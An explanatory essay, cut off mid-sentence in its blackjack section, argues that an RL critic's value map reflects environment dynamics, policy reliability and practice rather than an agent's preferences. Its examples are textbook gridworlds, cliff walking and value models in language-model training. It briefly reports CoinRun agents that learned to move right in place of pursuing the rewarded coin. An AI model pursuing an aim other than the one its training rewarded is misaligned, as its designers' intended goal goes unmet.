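# Why a high critic value signals favorable circumstances rather than what an agent wants

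## What a critic predicts and how its output is misread

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Many such programs contain a critic, which is a network or, in small problems, a table that estimates how much reward will follow from the present situation. Researchers often draw these estimates as pictures, with high-scoring situations in one color and low-scoring ones in another. These pictures show how much reward is predicted to follow from each situation. They usually don't show what the program wants, though they are easily misread that way.

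### The basic terms

The chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), sets out the formal framework. It also provides the running example used here, a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery.

The agent is the part of the robot that makes decisions; everything else, including the battery and the motors, is part of the environment. A state is the situation in which the agent decides, and here there are two, high charge and low charge. An action is one of the agent's options: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or (when the charge is low) return to base and recharge. After each action the environment returns a reward, which is a single number: one point per can, and minus three if the battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue the robot.

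The policy is the rule, fixed or learned, that gives the probability of each action in each state. The dynamics are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next after an action, such as the chance that a search drains a full battery. The return is the sum of future rewards, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ is 0.9, a can that arrives ten steps from now counts about 0.39 times as much as one that arrives on the next step.

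Three further quantities build on the return. The state value, V(s), is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on. The action value, Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage, A(s,a), is Q(s,a) minus V(s). *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (2025) defines it as a comparison between taking a particular action and drawing one from the policy's own distribution. An action with a positive advantage has a higher expected return than the policy's average in that state, however good or bad the state is.

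*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing reward with value first among its practical pitfalls. A full battery earns the robot no reward, but it can still have a high value because the robot tends to collect cans afterward.

### Where the number comes from

The value of a state depends on the values of the states that may come after it. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses that dependence for a given policy π:

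V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Σₛ′,ᵣ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ V(s′) ]

The bracket holds the reward r for one step plus the discounted value of the next state s′. The inner sum averages the bracket over the possible rewards and next states after action a, and the outer sum averages the result over the actions the agent might take in s. V therefore depends on four separate things: the reward r, the dynamics p(s′, r | s, a), the policy π(a|s), and the discount factor γ.

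Made-up figures for the robot show how much each of the four matters. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average and drains a full battery half the time, while waiting brings in one and a half cans and uses no charge. The robot searches when its charge is high and waits when it is low, and γ is 0.9. Solving the Bellman equation for the two states gives the top row of this table, and each other row changes one thing.

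| Case | V(high charge) | V(low charge) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 15.9 | 15.0 |
| Reward: a search brings in three cans | 17.7 | 15.0 |
| Dynamics: a search drains the battery one time in ten | 17.6 | 15.0 |
| Policy: the robot recharges when its charge is low | 13.8 | 12.4 |
| Discount factor: γ is 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 |

A richer office and a sturdier battery would each raise the critic's score for a full battery to almost the same value. Someone who saw only the score could not tell which change had occurred, and could not justifiably conclude that the robot wants a full battery more than before.

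### Actors, critics and value maps

The exact V is rarely available outside small problems, so programs learn an estimate of it. Actor-critic methods, a large family of algorithms, train an actor that selects actions alongside a critic that estimates how much reward lies ahead.

In the one-step version that Sutton and Barto describe, the actor samples an action from its probabilities, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. The program then computes an error, r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the difference between the new estimate for the earlier state, r + γV(s′), and the critic's original estimate, V(s). It moves the critic's estimate for s toward the new one, and it makes the action just taken more likely if the error was positive and less likely if it was negative. Subtracting V(s) speeds up learning which action is best in a state, because in some states every action has a high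 value and in others every action has a low one.

After training, the actor can run without the critic, though some other algorithms choose actions by comparing value estimates. The actor and critic may also share most of a neural network. *Understanding RL Vision*, a study of an agent for the video game CoinRun, describes a single network that takes in one small image and outputs a probability for each available action and a value estimate.

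A critic's scores can disagree with an agent's choices even when both come from the same network. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) describes an experiment in which each distinct action among an agent's four candidates was tried for one step in a copy of the environment, and the critic scored the resulting states. Choosing the action that led to the best-scoring state raised the success rate to 70.4 percent, from 56.9 percent when the agent went by majority vote among its candidates. The critic's scores evidently contained information about what comes next that the agent's own choices did not reflect. The critic therefore need not determine what the agent does, and its scores may not show what the agent is inclined to do.

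A value map is any picture that colors states, screens or time steps by the critic's estimate. For a small grid world, the map is the grid with a number or a color in each cell. The textbook chapter also maps a golf hole with contour lines. Each stroke subtracts one point, so the value of a spot is minus the number of strokes still needed from there. For a player who uses only a putter, the green has a value of −1, the ground within one putt of the green −2, and so on out to −6 at the tee. The sand traps have a value of minus infinity because a putter cannot get the ball out of them. The contours depend on both the ground and the club, so they would shift if the player also had a driver, even though the player would still be aiming for the same hole.

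Video games have far too many states to show in a grid. One solution is a value trace, which plots the critic's estimate at every time step of an episode (one complete run of the game). In the CoinRun study, the only reward is a fixed bonus for collecting the coin at the end of the level, so the trace is roughly the critic's estimate of the chance of finishing, discounted for delay. The study also highlights the objects on screen that raised or lowered the estimate, labeling them "good news" or "bad news". The estimate can be wrong. At one point it jumped from 95 to 98 percent for a single step because the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin, and the agent kept playing as before.

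Another method is to record the network's internal activity for thousands of screens and reduce it to two dimensions, so that screens the network processes similarly appear close together. Each screen is a dot, colored by its value estimate. These colored embeddings look much like geographical maps, with bright and dark regions, and are easy to read the same way.

### The misreading

The misreading is an inference. It goes from "V is higher at s than at t" to "the agent prefers s to t".

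The field's vocabulary encourages this misreading. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter introduces value functions as estimates of ["how good it is for the agent to be in a given state"](#). Elsewhere, they call values the "long-term desirability" of states and liken them to a farsighted judgment of how pleased or displeased we are with our situation. They also define "good" strictly as expected return, but people remember the plain-language gloss. It appears in current research too. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) study an agent in Crafter, a simplified 2D relative of Minecraft. They suggest that states with a negative predicted value can be considered "depressed states", and present their method as a way to probe what an agent values.

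A better reason for the mistake is that the inference sometimes works. A tic-tac-toe program might look up the value of each position it could move to and choose the highest. Among those positions, the values do show which one the program will choose. People go wrong when they extend this comparison to states that were never options at the same time, or to programs that don't choose this way.

A value estimate also differs in kind from a preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective evaluation that compares one item with another, and distinguishes it from concepts that concern matters of fact. V(s) concerns a matter of fact because the average return over many runs of the policy from s approaches it, and a critic whose estimate differs from V(s) is wrong. No such test could show that a preference for tea over coffee is wrong.

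The agent could have a preference between s and t even though it never gets to choose between them. The same encyclopedia entry points out that people have real preferences about how a lottery comes out, although nobody chooses the result. The better objection to reading V as a preference is that V can differ between two states for reasons that have nothing to do with what the agent would choose.

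### Two things "prefer" can mean

Here, "want" and "prefer" refer to a disposition that shows itself in choice and don't imply that the agent feels anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices, while many economists identify them with choice behavior or dispositions to choose. In *Preferences*, Guala argues that preferences are dispositions that depend on beliefs, and that quite different mechanisms can produce them, in committees as well as in people. This account can apply to a trained network without settling whether the network has a mind.

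Even so, "prefer" is still ambiguous, as an example from Guala shows. Tony likes Pizza Vesuvio better than Pizza Bella Napoli but believes Vesuvio is closed tonight, so he goes to Bella Napoli. Vincent goes to Bella Napoli because he likes it better. It would be wrong to conclude from their identical choices that they have the same tastes.

An agent's outcome preference is for the result it would bring about if every result were equally certain, quick and easy to get. Tony has an outcome preference for Vesuvio. An agent's prospect preference is for the option it takes given the actual odds, delays and effort involved, and tonight Tony has a prospect preference for Bella Napoli. "The agent prefers s to t" could mean either kind of preference, and a higher V for s doesn't establish that the agent has either one.

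Being in a state is a bit like holding a lottery ticket, and V is what the ticket is worth on average. The encyclopedia's entry on decision theory describes a traveler who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. If Amsterdam is worth 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok is worth 0.75. A ticket with a 90 percent chance of Bangkok and a 10 percent chance of Amsterdam is then worth 0.675, while a ticket with an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam is worth 0.5. The Bangkok ticket has the higher value, but the traveler would still rather go to Cardiff. Decision theorists distinguish desires for outcomes from beliefs about how the world will turn out. A value estimate combines the two into a single number by multiplying each outcome's worth by its probability and adding the results.

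The can-collecting robot shows that an agent following the best policy may not move to a state with better prospects, even when it can. In the starting case, the state value is 15.9 with a full battery and 15.0 with a low one. A robot with a low battery can go to base and be certain of a full one in a single step, but it stays put and waits for cans. Recharging has an action value of 14.3, and so an advantage of −0.7, because no cans arrive during that step. Waiting is the best action on a low battery if searching would end in a rescue half the time.

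A robot that always took the option with the most expected reward would accept a free battery swap, so in that limited sense the scores match a preference. But it would accept the swap in order to collect more cans, and the value map doesn't show the cans separately.

The discussion so far has assumed that the robot seeks cans because the reward counts cans, but that assumption needs its own evidence. Sutton and Barto write that the reward signal defines the goal of a reinforcement learning problem, which is a statement about the task. Training adjusts a network until its behavior earns reward in the training environment, and more than one aim can produce that behavior. For example, researchers rewarded CoinRun agents for reaching a coin, but the agents learned to move right. The critic learns to predict the training reward whatever the actor pursues, so its scores can accurately predict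 something the agent is not seeking.

Most high critic values that people mistake for preferences have one of three sources. The environment's dynamics may be forgiving, so that mistakes made in that state do little harm. Earlier luck may have put the agent in a good position. Or the agent may be skilled at the tasks it faces in that part of the environment.

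## A textbook gridworld: a peaked value map for an agent that moves at random

An environment's rewards and dynamics can produce sharp peaks in a value map even when the agent isn't trying to get anywhere. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a textbook chapter, includes an example in which an agent on a grid of 25 cells picks every move at random.

### The grid and its map

On each step the agent moves one cell north, south, east or west. If it tries to move off the edge, it stays where it is and loses one point. Cells A and B are in the top row. Any move from A, whatever its direction, earns 10 points and puts the agent in A′, at the bottom of the same column. Any move from B earns 5 points and puts the agent in B′, two cells below. All other moves earn nothing. The game never ends, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent chooses each direction a quarter of the time.

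Solving the Bellman equation for all 25 cells together gives the values below. *Chapter 3 Finite MDP*, a page in the documentation for the IntroRL software library, gets the same values by starting every cell at zero and applying the equation 49 times.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 3.3 | 8.8 (A) | 4.4 | 5.3 (B) | 1.5 |
| Row 2 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
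| Row 3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 (B′) | −0.4 |
| Row 4 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −1.2 |
| Row 5 | −1.9 | −1.3 (A′) | −1.2 | −1.4 | −2.0 |

An ordinary cell gets its value from its neighbors. The center cell gives no reward itself, and the four cells around it have values of 2.3, 0.4, −0.4 and 0.7. Their average is 0.75, and multiplying by the discount factor of 0.9 gives 0.675, which rounds to the 0.7 in the table.

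At A and B there is nothing to average, because all four moves have the same result:

V(A) = 10 + 0.9 × (−1.3) ≈ 8.8

V(B) = 5 + 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 5.4

(The book has 5.3 for B because it works from unrounded values.) A is worth less than the 10 points it gives, and B is worth more than its 5, because of where each one sends the agent. A′ lies on the bottom edge, where one random move in four hits the wall, and the agent is likely to lose points before it gets back up. From B′ it can't hit a wall on its first move, and both special cells are fairly close. Sutton and Barto explain that the expected gain from stumbling onto A or B from there outweighs the expected penalty for bumping into an edge.

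### Peaks without a preference

In color, this map would have a bright spot at A, a weaker one at B and a dark band along the bottom. The agent's behavior shows no preference for A and no avoidance of the lower edge, although the map looks like a picture of an agent with both. In the cell between A and B, it steps west to A, steps east to B, or walks into the wall above and loses a point, each a quarter of the time.

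Reversing the sign of every reward makes the problem clearer. Leaving A now earns −10 points, leaving B earns −5, and bumping into a wall earns +1. Since the policy is fixed, every value changes sign. A becomes the lowest cell on the map at −8.8, and the bottom-right corner becomes the highest at 2.0. Anyone who read the peaks as preferences would now have to conclude that the agent's preferences had reversed, even though it moves exactly as before.

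Even a value's sign depends on where the designer puts zero. Sutton and Barto ask readers to prove that adding a constant c to every reward in a task like this one raises every value by the same amount, c/(1 − γ). An extra 0.3 points per step would raise the values of all 25 cells by 3, leaving none negative.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) formalize the idea that such an agent pursues nothing. They measure how much better an observer can predict a policy's actions by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random. A mouse that always turns toward the cheese scores 0.69, and one that does so 80 percent of the time scores 0.19. They prove that a uniformly random policy scores zero whatever goal the observer proposes, and that any system scores zero for a goal it has no power to affect. The second result is relevant to A and B,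 the only cells where the agent's move makes no difference to what happens next, so even an agent with strong preferences couldn't reveal them there.

Random behavior doesn't always rule out a preference, since a person who let dice decide every move could still hope to reach A. But this agent consists only of four equal probabilities. It never uses the value table, which Sutton and Barto calculated separately, and it has no other part that could favor one cell. This makes a random policy a useful control for any method meant to detect preferences.

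### The same grid under the best policy

Sutton and Barto also solve the grid for an agent that always makes the best move:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 22.0 | 24.4 (A) | 22.0 | 19.4 (B) | 17.5 |
| Row 2 | 19.8 | 22.0 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| Row 3 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 17.8 | 16.0 (B′) | 14.4 |
| Row 4 | 16.0 | 17.8 | 16.0 | 14.4 | 13.0 |
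| Row 5 | 14.4 | 16.0 (A′) | 14.4 | 13.0 | 11.7 |

Every cell's value has risen, including that of the bottom-right corner, which goes from −2.0 to 11.7, although the rewards, dynamics and discount factor are unchanged. This agent never bumps into a wall, and from A′ it walks straight back up the column to A, so it collects 10 points on every fifth move. The value of A is therefore 10/(1 − 0.9⁵), or about 24.4.

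The ranking of the cells has also changed. B had the second-highest value under the random policy and is now eighth. The plain cell two steps below A used to score 0.7 to B's 5.3, and now scores 19.8 to B's 19.4. Each ranking is a correct prediction for its own policy.

Unlike the random walker, this agent favors some routes over others, as its moves show. From the cell just below B, it could step up to B and collect 5 points on the following move, but it turns left toward A instead.

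### What a different agent could do with the random map

The random walker's values can be useful to an agent that chooses its moves. Sutton and Barto's second example is a 4-by-4 grid with exits in two opposite corners, where every step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discounting. For a random walker, the value of a cell is minus the average number of steps it will take to leave, from −14 beside an exit to −22 in the two corners without exits. An agent that always moved to the neighboring cell with the highest value would leave by the shortest route, in three steps at most. Any preference for the exits would come from this agent's rule for choosing, since the random walker had none.

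Following a random walker's map doesn't always give the best policy. Sutton and Barto note that in general it guarantees only an improvement. In the 5-by-5 grid, an agent just below B that followed this map would step up to B, valued at 5.3, rather than left to a square valued at 2.3. It would then land in B′, climb back, and collect 5 points every third move. It would never leave this loop, even though the route through A is better, earning 10 points every fifth move.

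In some tasks, an agent can act optimally by always taking the action with the highest value under the random policy. He, Ye and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* for tasks in which each move has only one possible result, no two routes lead to the same state, and the only reward is a pass or fail at the end. In such a task, the random policy's value for an action is the probability of passing if every later move is random. In one of their examples, the agent types three letters from an alphabet of four, and four of the 64 possible strings win. A random third letter wins a quarter of the time after two correct letters and never after a wrong second letter. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action therefore avoids every dead end. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) reports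 that the same rule is often optimal in BRIDGE, a collection of test environments.

These results give a good reason to treat value maps as information about an environment. If a state has a high value under random play, success is easy to reach from that state, even by accident.

### Two corridors to the same prize

The grid combines rewards, walls and jumps, but a simpler made-up case can isolate the effect of dynamics. Two corridors are each five steps long, and the fifth step earns a 10-point prize and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the agent always walks forward. One corridor has a solid floor. In the other, the agent has a 10 percent chance at each step of falling into a pit, which ends the episode with no points.

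| Steps left to the prize | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid floor | 6.56 | 7.29 | 8.10 | 9.00 | 10.00 |
| Floor with pits | 3.87 | 4.78 | 5.90 | 7.29 | 9.00 |

On the solid floor, the agent gets the prize on the fifth step, after four rounds of discounting, so the start is worth 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56. In the other corridor, the agent has only a 90 percent chance of surviving each of the five steps, so the start is worth 6.56 × 0.9⁵ = 3.87.

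The prize, the policy and the discount factor are the same in both corridors, so the difference in value comes entirely from the floor. Given the choice, an agent that maximized expected return would take the solid corridor. That would be a prospect preference, but it wouldn't show a difference in outcome preference, because both corridors lead to the same prize.

The start of a solid corridor ten steps long would also have a value of 10 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 3.87. A short, dangerous walk can therefore have the same value as a long, safe one.

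### Recovering the dynamics from the values

One value on its own is ambiguous, but a full set of values can contain enough information to reconstruct how the environment works. When a move has a certain result, the Bellman equation can be rearranged to give the value of the next state:

V(s′) = (Q(s,a) − r) / γ

Someone who knows the reward can work out from the map where each jump leads by calculating this number and finding the state that has it. For cell A in the random walker's map, the calculation is (8.8 − 10)/0.9, or about −1.3, and only A′ has that value. For B, it gives about 0.3, and the closest match is B′ at 0.4.

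*Inferring Transition Dynamics from Value Functions* (Adamczyk, 2025) develops this method. Each move must always have the same result from a given state, the reward and discount factor must be known, and no two states may have the same value. On an empty 5-by-5 grid with random rewards, the method identified the result of every move in every cell when the values were precise. It can tolerate errors in the values of up to about a quarter of the smallest gap between two states' values. The method would fail on the best-policy map above, because the three ordinary cells next to A all have the same value, 22.0.

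Training an agent on several goals can resolve such ties, since two cells equally far from one goal are often at different distances from another. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a method called P-learning. P-learning keeps the learned values fixed and adjusts a model of the environment until it fits them, whereas ordinary value learning adjusts the values to fit the environment.

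The number of goals it needs depends on how much chance is involved. Letcher and colleagues prove that one goal is enough for almost any choice of rewards in a finite environment where each move has only one possible result. When moves have random results, their general guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states. They also prove that in some environments, values for a single goal don't determine the dynamics, even if they cover every possible policy and discount factor.

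They tested the method in FourRooms, a grid of 68 open cells divided by walls. To check each recovered model, they trained a new policy inside it and measured how well that policy did in the real grid on goals the original agent had never seen.

| Version of FourRooms | Effect of a move | Training goals | Return on new goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Always goes in the chosen direction | 1 | Optimal |
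| Windy | Veers to one side or the other half the time | 4 | Within about 1% of optimal |
| Teleporting | Normal, but four cells send the agent to a random cell in the opposite room | 20 | Within about 0.1% of optimal |

The researchers made the first two results easier to obtain by adding random noise to the rewards in the deterministic version, to prevent ties, and by restricting the model to moves between neighboring cells in the windy version. The teleporting result is more surprising because 20 goals is far below the 68 that the guarantee requires.

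Four goals were also enough in two environments with continuous motion. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, the recovered model was very accurate even though the learned action values were rough. In MountainCar, where a car has to build up speed to climb out of a valley, the researchers trained one agent to reach certain positions and another to reach certain speeds. Although the agents had different goals, the models recovered from their values were nearly the same, about 42 times closer to each other than either was to the true dynamics.

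*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* likewise argues that the critic of a Crafter agent forms an implicit model of its world. The recovery results don't establish that the agent consults this model when it acts, though the term "world model" can suggest that it does. P-learning requires the rewards and the policy as inputs, and the algebra would work equally well on a table of values calculated by hand. The guarantee for environments without chance holds for any policy, including a uniformly random one. A random walker's action values could therefore yield an accurate model of the grid, even though the walker has no goal in it.

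Working out what an agent wants requires evidence about its choices. *General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers dynamics from an agent's policy and goals, without using its values. It compares that problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from the best policy and the dynamics. Even with both, inverse reinforcement learning can fully determine the reward only by using the best policies for several different environments.

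## Cliff walking: the same cell scores differently when the agent is less reliable

The two corridors had different values because one floor was more dangerous. A value map can change just as much when the environment stays the same but the agent makes more mistakes. In Sutton and Barto's well-known example, an agent that sometimes moves at random has to get past a cliff.

### The grid and the two learning rules

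The grid has 4 rows and 12 columns. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner and has to reach the bottom-right corner, and the ten cells between them are the cliff. Every move gives a reward of −1, except that stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. There is no discounting, and an episode lasts until the agent reaches the goal.

Each move takes the agent where it chose to go, so the only randomness is in how it chooses. It usually takes the action with the highest estimated value, but 10 percent of the time it picks one of the four directions at random. These random moves help it discover better routes during training, but next to a cliff they can also take it over the edge.

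Sutton and Barto train one agent with a method called Sarsa and another with Q-learning. Both agents keep a table of action values and slip equally often, but they update the table differently:

Sarsa: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a) ]

Q-learning: Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [ r + max Q(s′,·) − Q(s,a) ]

Here α sets the size of the adjustment. In Sarsa, a′ is the action the agent actually takes next, so Sarsa learns values for the policy the agent is following, including its slips. Q-learning uses the highest action value in the next state, whatever the agent does there, so it learns values for the best possible policy.

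Suppose the table holds the correct values for an agent that never slips. A cell beside the cliff, five moves from the goal, has a value of −5, and the start has a value of −13. In that cell, the best action is worth −5, a step up or back is worth −7, and a step off the cliff is worth −113. When the agent enters the cell from the left, Q-learning always moves its estimate for that step toward −6. Sarsa moves its estimate toward −6 in 37 cases out of 40, toward −8 in two, and toward −114 in one, for an average target of −8.8. Later updates spread the lower value back to earlier cells along the edge.

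### What the slips cost

A random move goes downward a quarter of the time, so the agent steps down by accident with probability 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. In each cell beside the cliff, this adds an expected penalty of 2.5 points to the one-point penalty for each step. An agent that makes one move from each of the ten cells will fall with probability 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22 percent.

The shortest route follows the edge and takes 13 moves. Going along the top row takes 17, which loses four more points but avoids roughly 25 points in expected penalties. Sarsa learns a safer path through the upper part of the grid, while Q-learning learns the path along the edge and sometimes falls off. In Sutton and Barto's graph of 500 episodes, the Sarsa agent ends up earning about −25 per episode and the Q-learning agent about −50. Q-learning's values are correct for the best policy, but its agent isn't following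 that policy because it keeps slipping.

A simplified calculation shows how much reliability affects a single cell's score. Suppose the agent always takes the edge route, and the only slips that count are downward ones from the ten cells beside the cliff. The first of those cells is 11 moves from the goal.

| Share of moves that are random | Chance of falling in one pass | Value of the first edge cell |
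|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | −11.0 |
| 1% | 2.5% | −13.7 |
| 10% | 22% | −41.6 |
| 20% | 40% | −82.1 |

The cliff, the rewards and the intended route are the same in every row. Luck partly determines whether a particular episode includes a fall, but the average number of falls depends on the agent's reliability. Q-learning gives this cell the value in the top row, even though its agent moves randomly 10 percent of the time.

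Lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2021) compare Sarsa and Q-learning on a smaller grid with a 100-point penalty. Sarsa takes the action with the highest estimated value 80 percent of the time and learns to avoid the hazard. After 40 million updates, its values for six state-action pairs range from 6.8 to 15.6, while Q-learning's values for the same pairs range from 17.5 to 26.8.

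### Does the Sarsa agent dislike the edge?

One could reasonably object that the Sarsa agent's low scores for the edge reflect a preference after all, because the agent keeps away from the cliff and chooses its moves by comparing action values.

The cell values do reflect a preference between prospects. Given how often it slips, the agent takes the safer path over the shorter one. But this doesn't show that it dislikes the cells beside the cliff. It loses one point for stepping into one of them, the same as for any other safe cell. If the designer put up a railing, even an agent that slips would lose the fewest points by taking the edge route.

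Making the agent more reliable would have the same effect. Sutton and Barto note that if the share of random moves gradually shrank, both methods would converge to the optimal policy, which follows the edge. If the Sarsa agent avoided the edge cells because it disliked them, it would keep avoiding them even after it stopped moving randomly.

The value map doesn't match the agent's avoidance very well either. One cell beside the cliff is only two moves from the goal. Even with the risk of a fall included, it has a higher value than any cell in the first column, where the goal is at least 12 moves away. Yet the Sarsa agent normally bypasses that cell, and it starts every episode in the first column.

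### Uneven skill

Cliff walking gives the agent the same slip rate everywhere, but most trained agents are better at some things than others. On a larger map with two identical cliffs, if the designer started most training episodes near the western cliff, the agent might make random moves 1 percent of the time there and 10 percent at the eastern one. If a fall always sends the agent back to the start of the same cliff, the first edge cell then has a value of −13.7 in the west and −41.6 in the east.

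The difference in values would come from where the designer made the agent practice, even though the west would look like the agent's favorite area on a value map.

### Success rates in language-model training

Developers often train language models on questions whose answers a program can check. The model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text, so all the randomness comes from the model's own choices, as in cliff walking.

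With this reward and no discounting, the expected return equals the probability of success, as *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out. So a question's true value is the model's success rate on it. If a model solves 90 percent of simple addition problems and 10 percent of olympiad problems, their average values are 0.9 and 0.1. These values would be the same even if the model chose olympiad problems whenever it had the option.

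*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) uses a model's expected success rate on a question as one definition of how difficult the question is for that model. It notes that a task hard on a single attempt may be much easier with several.

Several recent training methods use a value model to predict this success rate before the model answers. *SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the value of a prompt as its "solvability". The method subtracts the predicted success rate from the actual result, so a correct answer to a hard question counts for more than a correct answer to an easy one. On 200 held-out prompts, the predictions correlated positively with the model's measured pass rates. The value model can also be much smaller than the model being trained. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better on average when trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter value model than with a full-sized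 one.

High-value questions aren't necessarily the ones that trainers want the model to work on. *Prompt Curriculum Learning for Efficient LLM Post-Training* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a value model to find questions of intermediate difficulty, which are the most useful for training. On two sets of math problems, the value model found these questions 12.1 and 16.9 times faster than having the model being trained attempt the questions first.

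### How accurate the predictions are

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, give detailed accuracy figures for a predictor that reads 256 questions a language model has already attempted, with the results, and estimates the model's chance of solving another one. They compared it with an ordinary critic that they kept updating as the language model trained.

The table reports AUC, which here is the probability that a predictor gives a higher score to a question the model usually gets right than to one it usually gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5.

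| Language model | Ordinary critic during training | Ordinary critic, unseen questions | V0, unseen questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.69 |

On unseen questions, the ordinary critic did worse than a predictor that always answered "50 percent". The critic's mean squared error was between 0.27 and 0.58, while that predictor's could never exceed 0.25. A high score for an unfamiliar state may therefore simply be a mistake.

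Another of their tests closely resembles the cliff-walking comparison. They took one question and two versions of a model saved at different points in training, and checked whether the predictor, V0, could identify which version was more likely to succeed. On unseen questions, its predictions were correct about 80 to 90 percent of the time. Since the question was the same for both versions, only the difference in their skill made its value differ.

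A 72-billion-parameter reward model scored each question without any information about which model would answer it. During training, its AUC was between 0.54 and 0.69, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for V0. A question's apparent difficulty is a poor substitute for information about how well a particular model performs.

A follow-up, *V0.5* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), combines these predictions with the results of a few actual attempts, because the predictor can be badly wrong on unfamiliar questions. When the two differ by more than chance would explain, the method relies more on the attempts and may run more of them.

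Many critics also estimate the chance of success at every token of an answer, and these estimates have problems of their own. Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, stopped answers partway through and had the model finish them many times to measure its real success rate from each point. The rate often changed sharply between nearby points, while the critic's estimate stayed almost flat. Part of the explanation is that the critic's training target at every point in an answer is the same final result, R. If v is the critic's estimate at each point and v̄ is its average over the answer, the training error splits into two parts:

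average of (v − R)² = (v̄ − R)² + average of (v − v̄)²

The second part penalizes the critic for any variation within an answer, even when the true chance of success has changed. Li and colleagues reduced the problem by training the critic on only three widely spaced points per answer. They found the same flattening in FrozenLake, a grid game in which a cell's value is the probability of reaching the goal, and it got worse as the grid grew. A value map of a large environment may therefore look smooth even where the true values differ sharply.

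*Hista and Numca* (2026) also reports that standard critics for language models regularly collapse to a simple baseline that gives no useful guidance. But in *Privy to the Foil* (2026), a standard critic correctly ranked 78 percent of pairs of nearly finished answers, and an improved critic correctly ranked 94 percent.

Even an accurate estimate wouldn't measure whether the current step was a good one. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a critic's score didn't drop when a model made an error that later led to a contradiction. The paper attributes this to the critic learning to predict whether the final answer will be correct. A model can recover from an error, just as an agent can step toward the cliff and still reach the goal.

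### Practice and confidence inside a language model

Practice can also raise a value-like signal inside a language model that has no separate critic. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked for a signal in Qwen3-8B that tracks whether its current attempt is going well. Using conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, they compared the model's internal activity just before and just after the text satisfied it. The resulting signal was also higher when the model expressed confidence in its math answers, and strengthening the signal made the model less likely to backtrack.

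They then trained the model on the questions and answers from a benchmark of either grade-school math problems or science questions. The signal rose on new questions from the benchmark the model had trained on, but not on a different math benchmark.

Across 55,000 chat prompts, the signal was highest for requests to extract specific information in a fixed format. The lowest-scoring prompts included questions about whether Taiwan is part of China and a request for a one-paragraph synopsis of *Swan Lake*, so a dislike of politics would not explain all the low scores. Jiang and colleagues interpret the differences as reflecting how confident the model is that it can fulfill the request.

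One of their experiments complicates that interpretation. They trained each of 50 versions of the model to choose a particular word from lists. That word then produced the strongest signal in 36 percent of trials, up from 21 percent before training. But the increase appeared only when the word was in the model's own response, and strengthening the signal for a word in the user's list didn't make the model choose it more often. Practice and a trained preference can both raise the signal, so we can't tell from a high reading alone which of them caused it.

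## Blackjack: a good hand has a high value that no choice produced

In blackjack, the cards decide much of what happens, unlike in cliff walking, where every fall came from one of the agent's own random moves. A blackjack player can start in one of the most valuable positions in the game before making any choice.

### A value map over hands

Sutton and Barto use a simple version of the game. The player and the dealer each get two cards, and one of the dealer's cards is face up. Face cards count as 10, and an ace counts as 1 or 11. The player can keep drawing cards ("hitting") or stop ("sticking"), and loses immediately by going past 21 ("going bust"). The dealer then draws until reaching 17 or more. If neither goes bust, the total closer to 21 wins. The reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, with no discounting, so the value of a hand is the chance of winning minus the chance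 of losing.

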